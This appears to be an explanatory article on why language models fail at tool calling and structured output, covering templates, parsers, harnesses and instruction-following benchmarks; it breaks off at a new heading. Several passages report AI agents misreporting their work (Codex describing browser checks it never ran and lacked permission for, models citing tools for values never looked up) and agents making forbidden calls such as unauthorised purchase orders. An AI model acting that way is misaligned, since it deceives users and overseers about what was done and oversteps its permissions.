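# Why large language models fail to follow instructions in tool calling and structured output

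## What happens when a model is asked to call a tool or return JSON?

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. Developers now use two techniques, tool calling and structured output, to build these models into larger programs, where the models look up orders, edit files, issue refunds or turn an e-mail into a database record. In tool calling, also known as function calling, the model writes a request in an agreed format and other software carries it out. In structured output, the model writes its answer in a form that a program can read, usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results.

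Both techniques rest on instruction following, which here means producing output or actions that satisfy the explicit requirements in the prompt. A program that expects a number in a field named `celsius` usually can't interpret output in slightly the wrong form, as a person reading a chat answer could. Models sometimes skip a tool, choose the wrong one, invent an argument or wrap the JSON in prose. The programs around the model also sometimes lose or alter correct calls, and the two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the model and those programs send each other.

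### The request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in Boston. The developer's instructions require the assistant to call a weather tool and then return a JSON object with two fields, the temperature in Celsius and whether it is raining. The weather lookup is therefore a required call.

Two programs stand between the user and the model. The harness builds the prompt, executes tool calls and returns their results. The serving software runs the model, samples its output and parses that output into messages and tool calls. Open-source serving software includes vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and llama.cpp. Companies such as OpenAI run their own serving software behind their APIs.

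The harness sends the serving software the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and types that a JSON object may contain:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
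    "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["city"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This schema permits one field, `city`, whose value must be text, and forbids any other. A second schema can describe a final answer made up of a number and a true-or-false value. Schemas govern only the shape of the output, so a call for the weather in Austin satisfies the first schema even if the user asked about another city. Engineers have to catch such valid but wrong output by other means.

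### From messages to tokens

When a model is given tools, the serving software first writes their definitions into the prompt as text, and later turns the model's generated text back into a structured call (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*). To build the prompt, the software uses a chat template, a set of model-specific rules that joins all the messages into one string and marks where each begins and ends. It then splits the string into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's open models, gives a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens and a rule of thumb of three to four English characters per token. A few of the tokens are control tokens, which don't represent text but mark things like the start of a turn.

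Qwen3's template puts the tool schemas inside the system message, between a pair of tags, followed by a sentence that describes how to write a call. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company also inserts function definitions into the system message for its hosted models, in a syntax it has trained them on. The definitions therefore take up context, and customers pay for them as input.

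OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models with downloadable weights, prints one such sequence in full for a question about the weather in San Francisco. It opens with a system message giving the date and the level of reasoning. Next, a developer message contains an instruction to be friendly and the weather function, which has been rewritten as a type declaration in the style of the TypeScript programming language. The user's question follows. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

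A rule such as "always call the weather tool first" reaches the model as tokens in the same sequence as the user's question. Any priority the rule has comes from training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts between messages by rank, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

### Sampling the next token

At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. A setting named temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

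```
p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j) / T)
```

Suppose that after the Boston question only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: the one that opens a tool call, with a score of 3; "The", with 2; and "I", with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the tool-call token's probability to 88%, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 55%. Greedy decoding, which servers usually offer as temperature zero, takes the highest-scoring token every time. In principle it should always produce the same text, but in practice the output still varies somewhat.

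The drawn token joins the sequence and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, so an early draw affects everything after it. If "The" comes up, the model will likely continue with a fluent sentence about the weather in Boston without looking it up. Wang and Sang (2026) found in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* that, at a temperature of 0.6, two random seeds led to different first attempts at the code on 95 of 100 programming problems. On 16 of them, the solution passed with one seed and failed with the other.

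### The call as text

If the token drawn opens a tool call, the model writes the function's name and arguments by the same process. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, an open model asked for the temperature in Paris writes short JSON containing the function's name, the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius". The tool has not yet run, because "a model cannot actually call the tool itself", according to the guide. The developer Armin Ronacher calls this "rather crude in-band signalling" (Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*), because the markers that identify a tool call are in the same stream as ordinary prose.

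Model developers use different sets of marks. The table below adapts Qwen's and OpenAI's documented formats to the Boston request and includes a plain JSON format that Red Hat, a software company, uses to show how formats vary.

| Format | What marks the call | What the model writes inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tags around JSON (Qwen) | An opening and a closing tag | `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Boston"}}` |
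| Plain JSON (Red Hat) | Only the field names | `{"tool_calls": [{"function": {"name": "get_weather", "parameters": {"city": "Boston"}}}]}` |
| Special tokens (OpenAI) | A header of special tokens that names the function and announces JSON, and another special token to end the call | `{"city": "Boston"}` |

These differences look small to a human reader, but they determine how easily a program can recognize a tool call. Tags and special tokens mark the call unambiguously. Plain JSON is harder to recognize. In the Boston task, the final answer is also a JSON object, so only the field names distinguish a request for the weather from a report of it. The second format also puts the arguments under `parameters`, while the first uses `arguments`.

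The parser is the part of the serving software that does this searching. When it finds a call, it moves the name and arguments out of the message text and into a separate field, usually `tool_calls`. The harness reads that field, finds the matching function, checks the arguments and runs the function. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Qwen's template presents tool results to the model as a special kind of user message. The model then generates again, and if all goes well it writes `{"celsius": 4, "raining": true}`. This response contains no call, which a typical harness treats as a sign that the work is finished.

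### Asking, checking and enforcing

A developer can ask for the two-field object by describing it in the prompt, possibly with few-shot examples, which are sample inputs paired with the desired outputs. This takes little effort, but the model can still write something else. The model can also pick up more than the format from the examples. Wang and Sang had to rewrite the examples in a template they had borrowed because those examples called a `get_weather` function that their experiment did not offer, and they expected the model to copy the call.

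Clear instructions help. Tang and Zheng ran small models on their own computers and added a plain-text list of tools and a description of the call format to the standard request. The average share of turns with a valid call rose from 59% to 89% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 60% to 82% for Meta's Llama-3.2. When they removed the tool list from the standard request and kept only the plain text, Llama-3.2 fell to 44%, apparently because this bypassed the native format it supports. They ran only eight task instances per model, so the figures are imprecise.

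After the model generates its output, the harness checks it against the schema. If the output does not fit, the harness returns an error message and lets the model try again. Each retry requires another generation and may also fail.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation. At each step, the serving software blocks every token that would break the schema. Providers offer this under names such as strict mode. OpenAI recommends leaving it on for all function calls and describes the alternative as "best effort". Strict mode guarantees that a call follows the schema once the model has begun one. A separate setting controls whether the model must call a tool, and OpenAI's default lets it call none. A developer who needs the Boston lookup every time can change that setting to require a call.

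### Where the weather call can fail

If the harness's log shows no tool call and the user has received a vague apology, the model may never have written the call. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, gives typical wording for such cases, including a claim that the tool timed out. A model may also report work it never did. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported a series of checks in a web browser. The user had never given it permission to use those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

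A tool call can also be missing because the model never ran. Tang and Zheng sent the same tool request to four serving programs. Ollama rejected it for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-3 because its configuration marks those models as lacking tool support, while llama.cpp ran the identical weights without an error. vLLM also rejected the request by default, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text. After several retries, their test harness logged a generic error sentence as the assistant's reply. Anyone counting tool calls from that log would give Phi-3 a score of zero, even though the model never received the request.

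When Tang and Zheng enabled tool calling in vLLM, the logs still showed no calls from two small models. Phi-3 had answered in prose, which is a failure of the model. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model had written the call, but inside a fenced block of JSON that the parser did not recognise, so its identical log entry came from a parser mismatch.

### Parser mismatch

A parser mismatch occurs when a model writes in a different format from the one the parser is built to read. This can easily happen by accident because the operator of the serving software often chooses the parser by hand. vLLM's *Tool Calling* instructs the operator to name a parser at launch, and its Llama 3.1 example also names a matching chat template.

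Wang and Sang measured the effect with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Guidance for the wider Qwen2.5 family is to use a parser named Hermes, which accepts a call only between particular tags, but the Coder model tended to omit them. On 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, the parser found no calls, although 166 of the responses contained JSON that met the test's criterion for one. The server returned a success code and an empty list of tool calls, as it would for an answer in prose.

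Installing a parser made for the Coder model and changing the chat template together recovered 196 of the 200 calls, but neither change recovered any calls on its own. Both were needed because the template influences what the model writes and the parser determines what counts as a call. On a set of simple single-call questions, the official score rose from 0.00 to 0.96.

To test whether the new template had improved the model, Wang and Sang searched 100 of the original responses with a more lenient program, without generating new ones. It found 97 calls that fitted the schema's structure, and 92 of those passed the official checker, so most of the correct calls were already in the original responses. The parser did not seem to be malfunctioning, because Wang and Sang found no call in the expected format that it had missed in 4,254 stored responses.

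The error can be larger with better models. The server reported no calls from any of the five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder run with the mismatched parser. But the number of unparsed responses that looked like calls rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. For Qwen3 models, whose format matches the parser, that number never exceeded 2 in 100.

These results concern fairly small models and a single version of vLLM, and some failures still come from the model itself. In 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the same repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the model still failed most of the tasks. It solved 10, compared with 7 before the repair, a difference that chance could explain.

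A parser can also fail partially. Red Hat warns that a parser that looks for `arguments` may receive `parameters` instead and pass on an empty set of values, so the weather tool runs with no city. A parser built for one call per response may drop the second and third. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a subtler fault that Laguna's developers found in open-source parsers. Servers often stream output in small chunks, and these parsers could produce an invalid call when a chunk held more than one token. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026) points out that models that write out their reasoning first need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the answer. Wilson, who works with voice agents, has also seen an agent read the markup aloud to the customer when the parser missed a call.

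In a longer task, one missed call can end the run because the harness treats a message without a call as the final answer. A developer reported this in a support forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. The agent could answer questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed five or more, a raw call eventually appeared as text and the agent stopped, although the server had parsed the earlier calls in the same run.

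### Rejection and repair

Once a call is parsed, the harness checks whether it matches the tool's schema. If the model writes `location` where the schema has `city`, a strict harness rejects the call and returns an error. Ronacher says that Pi, a coding agent, does this when a model adds invented fields to a file edit. A forgiving harness corrects the call and runs it. Ronacher read the compressed code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it accepts alternative parameter names and discards unknown fields, mostly without notice.

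Repairing calls this way can improve results more than better instructions do. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested rules that correct recurring errors in a call before it reaches its function, such as changing `expression` to the required `math_expression`. Improved prompts alone raised the score on the Berkeley test by 5.8 percentage points, and adding the rules brought the total gain to 14.2 points. However, a log of executed calls then no longer shows how often the model departed from the schema.

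Whether anyone notices a failure also depends on how the harness reacts. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bug reports from four agent projects, each involving a failure triggered by a particular model response. In 108 of them the agent continued and gave a wrong result with no warning, and in 71 it crashed. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, accounted for 37 of the crashes. In LangChain's most discussed case, the model replied with a polite offer of help, the harness could not parse that as an action, and the program stopped with an error. Silent errors are probably more common than these counts suggest, because people report only the failures they notice.

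Even an accepted call can change before it reaches the tool. If the weather tool were a command-line program and the city were New York, the operating system might split the name into two arguments. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) documents calls that lost their quotation marks or part of their arguments in this way. It also describes a coding agent, Qwen Code, whose commands were cut off at the first line break.

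Reading the model's raw output, before any parser has processed it, answers most of these questions. *AgentRobustBench* classifies failures from that text. Tang and Zheng recommend checking first whether the server refused the request or returned nothing, then whether it has the right parser for the model, and blaming the model only after ruling out both. As a control, Wang and Sang suggest sending the same server a request that forces a call and checking whether a correctly named one comes back. For the Boston request, this takes about a minute and can save days of rewriting a prompt that didn't cause the failure.

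## How well do models follow explicit instructions?

Raw output can show whether the model or the surrounding software caused a particular failure, but not how often models fail. To measure that, researchers write hundreds of prompts with explicit requirements, send them to many models and count how many requirements the answers meet. Most of these tests require only a text reply, so the harness and the parser are unlikely to lose any of it. The best published scores range from 27% on one test to 96% on another. The tests cover different models, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the prompts require and how the answers are scored.

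### Requirements that code can check

The most widely used test is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts combines a writing task with one or more of 25 kinds of requirement. One task is to write a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Other prompts require a keyword to appear a certain number of times, or the answer to be in JSON. A short Python function checks each kind of requirement, so nobody has to judge the quality of the writing.

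Models now do very well on it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that even some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80%.

GPT-5's failure rate of about one in twenty-five on IFEval is an unreliable guide to how often it fails to follow instructions in general, because IFEval's list of requirements is public and developers train for it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers generated training examples from that list. GPT-5's score also fell by 18.3% when Dong and colleagues required the model to pass ten variants of each prompt.

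Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how much of the skill carries over to 58 kinds of requirement that IFEval lacks. These include keeping a ratio of two statements to every question, writing every nth word in French and using every standard punctuation mark at least once. The researchers collected some requirements from people who use language models, wrote others themselves and kept those that a Python function could easily check. They attached the requirements to real user requests from the unreleased part of a large collection of chat logs, so no model could have trained on the prompts. Annotators confirmed that each request and requirement made sense together.

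On IFBench's 300 prompts, leading models of early 2025 such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Performance can also vary widely between types of requirement. An earlier training stage of Tülu 3 scored 94% on one group of IFEval's formatting requirements and 7% on IFBench's requirements about individual words.

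Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular requirements rather than the general skill. This probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, since in their training experiments even changing the range of numbers in familiar requirements, such as sentence limits, lowered scores. But they also deliberately chose hard requirements. A person would find it easier to write 400 words than to keep a ratio of two statements to every question, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

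Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* results page in November 2026, with 83.3%. Another Grok model and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. The company runs 294 of the prompts five times each and averages the results.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its general index of model ability because the test no longer separated the leading models. Even the best of them still fail about one prompt in six. A high IFBench score is weak evidence of general ability. MiniMax-M3 is within half a point of the IFBench lead, yet it scored 44 on the June index, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model available at the time. IFBench's requirements have been public since 2025, so some of the rise in scores may come from training aimed at them, as happened with IFEval.

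Both tests can score an answer strictly or loosely. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring first removes things like an opening line or marks for bold type, so an answer can still pass if it has "Sure, here is your JSON" before the JSON. The strict score is the better guide for structured output, because a program that reads the answer may fail to parse it with the extra text.

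### Requirements met and answers that meet them all

A percentage for instruction following can mean either of two things. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, call them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy:

```
instruction-level accuracy = requirements met / all requirements checked
prompt-level accuracy      = answers that meet every requirement / all answers
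```

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each of which should meet five requirements, and it misses ten of the fifty. Its instruction-level accuracy is 80%. Its prompt-level accuracy depends on where the misses fall:

| Where the misses fall | Requirements met | Answers that meet all five |
|---|---|---|
| One in every answer | 80% | 0% |
| Independently, with a 20% chance for each requirement | 80% on average | 33% on average |
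| All in two answers | 80% | 80% |

The middle row comes from multiplying 0.8 by itself five times. Measured results can come close to this kind of calculation. When Harada and colleagues tested prompts with ten requirements each, the product of the success rates for the individual requirements was, on average, within about two percentage points of the share of prompts where the model met all ten. By the same arithmetic, a model that meets each requirement 90% of the time will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

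The first measure may be good enough for someone who will edit the answer anyway, but a program usually needs the second, because a record with four correct fields and one missing can be as useless to it as no record.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, IFBench results are prompt-level scores, meaning that an answer passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. IFBench prompts contain at most two requirements, and IFEval prompts contain at most three, with an average of about 1.5, so a prompt-level score can't differ much from the share of individual requirements met. If GPT-5's 95.9% on IFEval is also a prompt-level score, the model meets roughly 97% of individual requirements. At that rate, if misses are independent, it would fully satisfy only about 70% of prompts with twelve requirements each, even if the requirements were no harder.

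### Instructions from working agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions built from the system prompts of 50 real agents. Forty of the agents came from public code repositories, including the coding tool Cursor, and the other ten were in industrial use. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and annotators rewrote them to resemble real ones. The result was 707 instructions, each consisting of a system prompt and a request. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements, while IFEval's prompts average fewer than 50 words.

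No model followed even 30% of these instructions perfectly. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, came closest with 27.2%. OpenAI's o1-mini met the largest share of individual requirements, 59.8%. GPT-4o, which scores 87.0% on IFEval, met 58.5% of the requirements and followed 26.4% of the instructions perfectly.

GPT-4o's misses must have been heavily concentrated in some of the instructions. If every instruction had twelve requirements, and each requirement had the same independent chance of being missed, GPT-4o would have fully followed about 0.2% of the instructions. The real figure is more than a hundred times higher. Such concentration is plausible because the prompts come from very different agents, and some contain far fewer or far easier requirements than others. An average over 50 agents is therefore a poor forecast for any one of them.

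Qi and colleagues classified each requirement by how the prompt presents it and by what it concerns, so each one counts in one of the first three rows below and one of the last three. The figures are the shares of requirements met.

| Requirement | Example | o1-mini | Range for all 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | Include the word "paper" | 59.8% | 45.6–59.8% |
| Conditional | Include it if the answer exceeds 100 words | 37.5% | 24.3–41.5% |
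| Shown by example | Follow the structure of a sample answer | 80.8% | 50.5–87.0% |
| Formatting | Put file names in backticks | 66.1% | 42.0–66.1% |
| Meaning | Keep to a given tone | 59.1% | 46.9–62.5% |
| Tools | Use the correct parameter types | 43.2% | 39.8–45.7% |

Conditional requirements had the lowest scores for almost every model. The test counts them only when the condition holds, so the model has to recognise that it holds and then act on it. Sometimes the condition concerns the model's own output, as with the 100-word example, and the model can't be sure that it applies until it has written most of the answer. Requirements conveyed through few-shot examples had the highest scores. Models may follow patterns in examples more reliably than stated rules, although the examples may also have conveyed easier requirements.

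The tool requirements include parameter types, which functions the agent may use and whether it may go online. On these, the models scored within six points of each other, from 39.8% for a small Mistral model from an older generation to 45.7% for Qwen3-32B. For every other kind of requirement, the best and worst models were at least 14 points apart.

Something other than general ability seems to have held all the models back on tools, possibly including the test's design. The test put the tool descriptions in the text of the system prompt, and Tang and Zheng found that this lowered Llama-3.2's rate of valid calls. For some requirements, GPT-4o also had to find the tool call in the response before code could check it, and any mistakes it made there would have affected all the models. These scores are weak evidence of how often an agent breaks a tool's schema when it uses a provider's own tool-calling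 interface.

It is also hard to say why a model does so much worse on AgentIF than on IFEval, because the prompts differ in length and in the number, kind and difficulty of their requirements. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) makes this criticism of the whole field and proposes a test in which every instruction is the same simple word substitution, so that only the amount of work varies. The models tested on AgentIF date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, given how far IFBench scores have risen since.

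### Rubrics and judge models

A Python function can't check whether an answer is friendly or whether it respects a preference the user mentioned six messages ago. To test such requirements, researchers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and have another language model, called a judge, decide whether the answer meets each one.

Researchers at Meta used this method in AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 dialogues (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics, which contain up to 20 criteria each. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers, which had to meet every criterion to pass. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 77.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 74.7%.

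These averages combine three kinds of dialogue. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of those in which a single message contained all the requirements, 73.9% of those in which requirements carried over from earlier messages, and 72.8% of those that tested obedience to a system prompt. The number of criteria can't explain the whole difference, because the dialogues with carried-over requirements had the fewest criteria, about six per answer. More reasoning before the answer helped some models a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% with full reasoning and 60.9% with minimal reasoning, but Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same either way.

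The experts kept only prompts that a model had already failed, so GPT-5's score probably understates how often it satisfies ordinary requests of similar complexity. An unreliable judge could raise the score.

Harada and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-4o judges whether answers follow instructions. They gave each of 216 IFEval tasks between one and ten compatible requirements that code can check, such as length limits, forbidden words and rules about capital letters. Then they scored the answers with both a program and GPT-4o. For prompts with five requirements, prompt-level accuracy, the share of answers that met every requirement, was 0.574 according to the program and 0.815 according to GPT-4o. For prompts with ten, the program gave 0.213 and GPT-4o gave 0.657, about three times the true figure.

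Harada and colleagues observe that the inflation is worst when there are many requirements. With ten requirements, 78.7% of the answers had at least one fault, and their figures imply that the judge passed at least roughly 56% of these. The minimum is about the same with five requirements. The judge may therefore have missed a similar share of faulty answers each time, with the inflation growing because there were more faulty answers to miss.

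This doesn't mean that AdvancedIF's scores are three times too high, because Harada and colleagues' requirements often depend on exact counts of words or characters, which code handles perfectly and language models handle badly. AdvancedIF includes many requirements that need some understanding of the text, and its judge is a newer reasoning model that assesses each criterion separately. Still, He and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf judge did not give the best results for training models, and they trained their own. The scores of 77.9% and 74.7% are close enough that errors by the judge could change their order.

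Checks by code have a different weakness, since they test only the literal requirement. A blog post that repeats the word "sleep" 400 times would meet IFEval's minimum length. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that testing only requirements that code can check leaves out much of what users ask for and makes some prompts seem contrived.

AgentIF combines the two methods where possible. For a rule about the length of an abstract, a model finds the abstract and code counts the words. Developers who test their own prompts can similarly use code to check field names, types, lengths and forbidden words, and a model judge to check tone and relevance. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's on a few dozen answers is worthwhile, since a judge that accepts half of the faulty answers makes a weak prompt look better than it is.

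### Whether the model followed the procedure

All of these tests focus on the model's output, but a model can produce a correct-looking answer without following the required procedure. In the Boston example, a model could skip the required weather call, guess `{"celsius": 4, "raining": true}`, and still return the right fields with the right types. On a mild day, the guess might even be close to the actual weather.

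IFEval and IFBench would not detect a missing tool call, because they check only the finished text. Harada and colleagues note that their own test leaves out procedures with several steps, such as summarising a text before analysing it. AgentIF checks whether a response follows the tool specifications, and some of AdvancedIF's system prompts contain rules about tool use. But AdvancedIF's rubrics apply only to the last answer in a dialogue, so they may not catch a step that the model skipped earlier.

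Many tests that run a whole agent don't fill this gap because they grade only the outcome. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such test, AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out 657 office tasks in simulated business software. When the agent finishes, a program checks the software's final state to determine which goals the agent achieved and whether it broke any guardrails, which are conditions that held at the start and must still hold at the end. Breaking a guardrail reduces the task's score to zero.

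Grading by outcome makes sense when several routes lead to the same goal, and guardrails can catch a change that the agent should not have made. They are much less likely to catch it when the agent skips a required check. For example, if a company requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the final database may contain the same refund whether or not the agent confirmed it. To detect the omission, a test needs the log of tool calls and a list of the calls that the instructions required.

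## Why do agents skip required tools, choose wrong ones or invent arguments?

A log of tool calls can show that a required call is missing, but not why. Suppose a shop's instructions tell its agent to look up an order before changing it, but the agent changes the order without looking it up. If no parser lost the lookup and no schema blocked it, the model caused the error. It may have filled in the order's details from memory, confused two similar tools, lacked an order number, or skipped the lookup to reach a seemingly complete answer sooner. Some of these explanations have much stronger evidence than others.

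### The decisions in a tool call

To handle a request, a model must decide whether it needs a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to pass, what order to make the calls in and how to use the result. Most classifications of tool errors cover only some of these decisions.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that ToolScan (Kokane et al., 2024) distinguishes seven types of error: too few calls, repeated calls, nonexistent function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values and output in an invalid format. A harness that checks calls against the schema can catch a nonexistent function or a wrong type, but not a missing call or a wrong value.

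Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, concentrates on whether the model calls a tool and what it does with the result. When a task requires a tool, a response can fail in three ways:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model makes no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but doesn't use what it returns.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool and adds invented details, such as a date that the tool never supplied.

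When a task needs no tool, the model can fail by calling one anyway (Unnecessary-Tool-Use) or by giving a wrong direct answer. The table matches both sets of categories to the decisions, using the shop as an example. It omits ToolScan's invalid format category, which concerns how the model writes the call.

| Decision | Example of an error | ToolScan | ToolFailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | Describing an order without looking it up | Too few or repeated calls | Tool-Skip, Unnecessary-Tool-Use |
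| Which tool? | Looking up the customer instead of the order | Nonexistent function | None |
| What arguments? | Sending a made-up order number | Wrong name, type or value | None |
| In what order? | Changing the order, then looking it up | None | None |
| How to use the result? | Offering to change an order that the lookup lists as shipped | None | Result-Ignore, Output-Fabrication |

### How often models skip the tool

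ToolFailBench has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The system prompt specifies when the model should call a tool and when it should answer directly. In tasks that require a tool, the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably learned in training, such as an unexpected share price, so an answer from memory is easy to spot. A program and two judge models vote on the label for each response.

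Soni reports results for 19 models, all from May 2026 or earlier, and the table shows six of them. The first four columns of figures cover tasks that required a tool, and the last covers tasks that didn't.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
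| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

For every model except the two Llamas, skipped calls made up more than two-thirds of the failures on tasks that required a tool. Once these models made the call, they usually used the result properly.

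Llama was recorded as skipping tools on a fifth of the questions that needed one, but it also called tools on 98% of the questions that didn't, so a tendency to answer without tools is unlikely to explain the skips. The test counts any response without a valid executed call as a skip, so some of these may have been malformed calls or calls that the serving software failed to recognise.

Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no clean calls at all on the tasks that required them. In several cases they still gave plausible values and cited a tool as the source, writing "Per" and the tool's name. A customer reading such an answer can't tell that the lookup never happened. Soni treats these answers as skips and leaves both models out of the ranking, partly because a parser may have lost some of Mistral's calls.

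### Required calls in written procedures

Each ToolFailBench task is a single question, but a company's procedures may require several calls and forbid others. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into lists of required and forbidden calls to test agents on such procedures. The six manuals include a hardware-purchasing procedure, a 16,644-word guide to airline cabin safety and the rules for a retailer's customer service.

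Their software selects related passages from a manual, and a language model uses them to write a task, such as ordering a particular monitor that is in stock. It then writes checks on the agent's log, which can require a call with certain arguments, forbid a call, or require one call to come before another. In the monitor task, the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor from the warehouse, and it must not create a purchase order.

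The language model may get these checks wrong, so it also writes a separate set of rules, based on the same passages, for when each tool may run. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls that either pass the checks but break the rules, or obey the rules but fail a single check. Either result suggests a mistake in the checks or the rules, and the language model has up to five rounds to fix it. Of the 703 tasks the software generated, 285 passed this process and a final inspection by the researchers.

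Anand and colleagues ran six models on each task five times. The models were fairly small, and included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the runs, 10,895 checks failed:

| Why the check failed | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 58% |
| A call that had to come before or after another was missing | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
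| The agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

Missing required calls and missing prerequisite checks together make up 76% of the failures. This is a share of failed checks rather than failed tasks, and one omission can cause several checks to fail. The 76% also includes some calls that the agent made with the wrong arguments, because these count as missing. Pure ordering errors may be rare partly because an agent has to make both calls to get their order wrong.

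Most of the tools that agents most often failed to call only retrieve information. Agents skipped a required lookup of item details 615 times, an inventory check 449 times and an order lookup 357 times. Many of the forbidden calls involved the same mistake. For example, agents wrongly created 178 purchase orders, often without first checking the stock. Agents also gave up too early in 224 cases, transferring a customer to a human when the rules required the agent to handle the request.

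### A skipped lookup

One retail task shows how a single shortcut produces several of these failures. A customer wants to swap item 7210 for item 7216 in an existing order and charge the difference to a card. The order can no longer be changed, so the correct response is to look up the relevant records and leave the order alone. These are the calls made by a model that passed and by two that failed:

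```
Passed:  find_user_id_by_email
         get_user_details
         get_order_details
         get_item_details (7210)
         get_item_details (7216)
         get_product_details

Failed:  get_order_details
         modify_pending_order_items
```

Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, passed in all five attempts. Qwen3 and Gemma 4, each with about 8 billion parameters, failed in all five. They skipped two item lookups, which counted as missing required calls, and tried to change the order, which counted as a forbidden call.

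The smaller models had looked up the order before trying to change it. If that lookup returned the order's status, as such tools usually do, the models also failed to use the decisive fact, which was already in the prompt. Looking up the two items would then not necessarily have helped.

Anand and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6 did best in the retail and airline tasks because it consistently looks up information before making changes. This can't be the whole explanation in retail, where Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also never made a change before their first lookup but passed fewer than 30% of their attempts.

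Qwen3.6's successful retail attempts contained an average of 4.1 lookups, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for the other models. But this may only be because it passed more of the tasks that needed many lookups.

### Answering from memory

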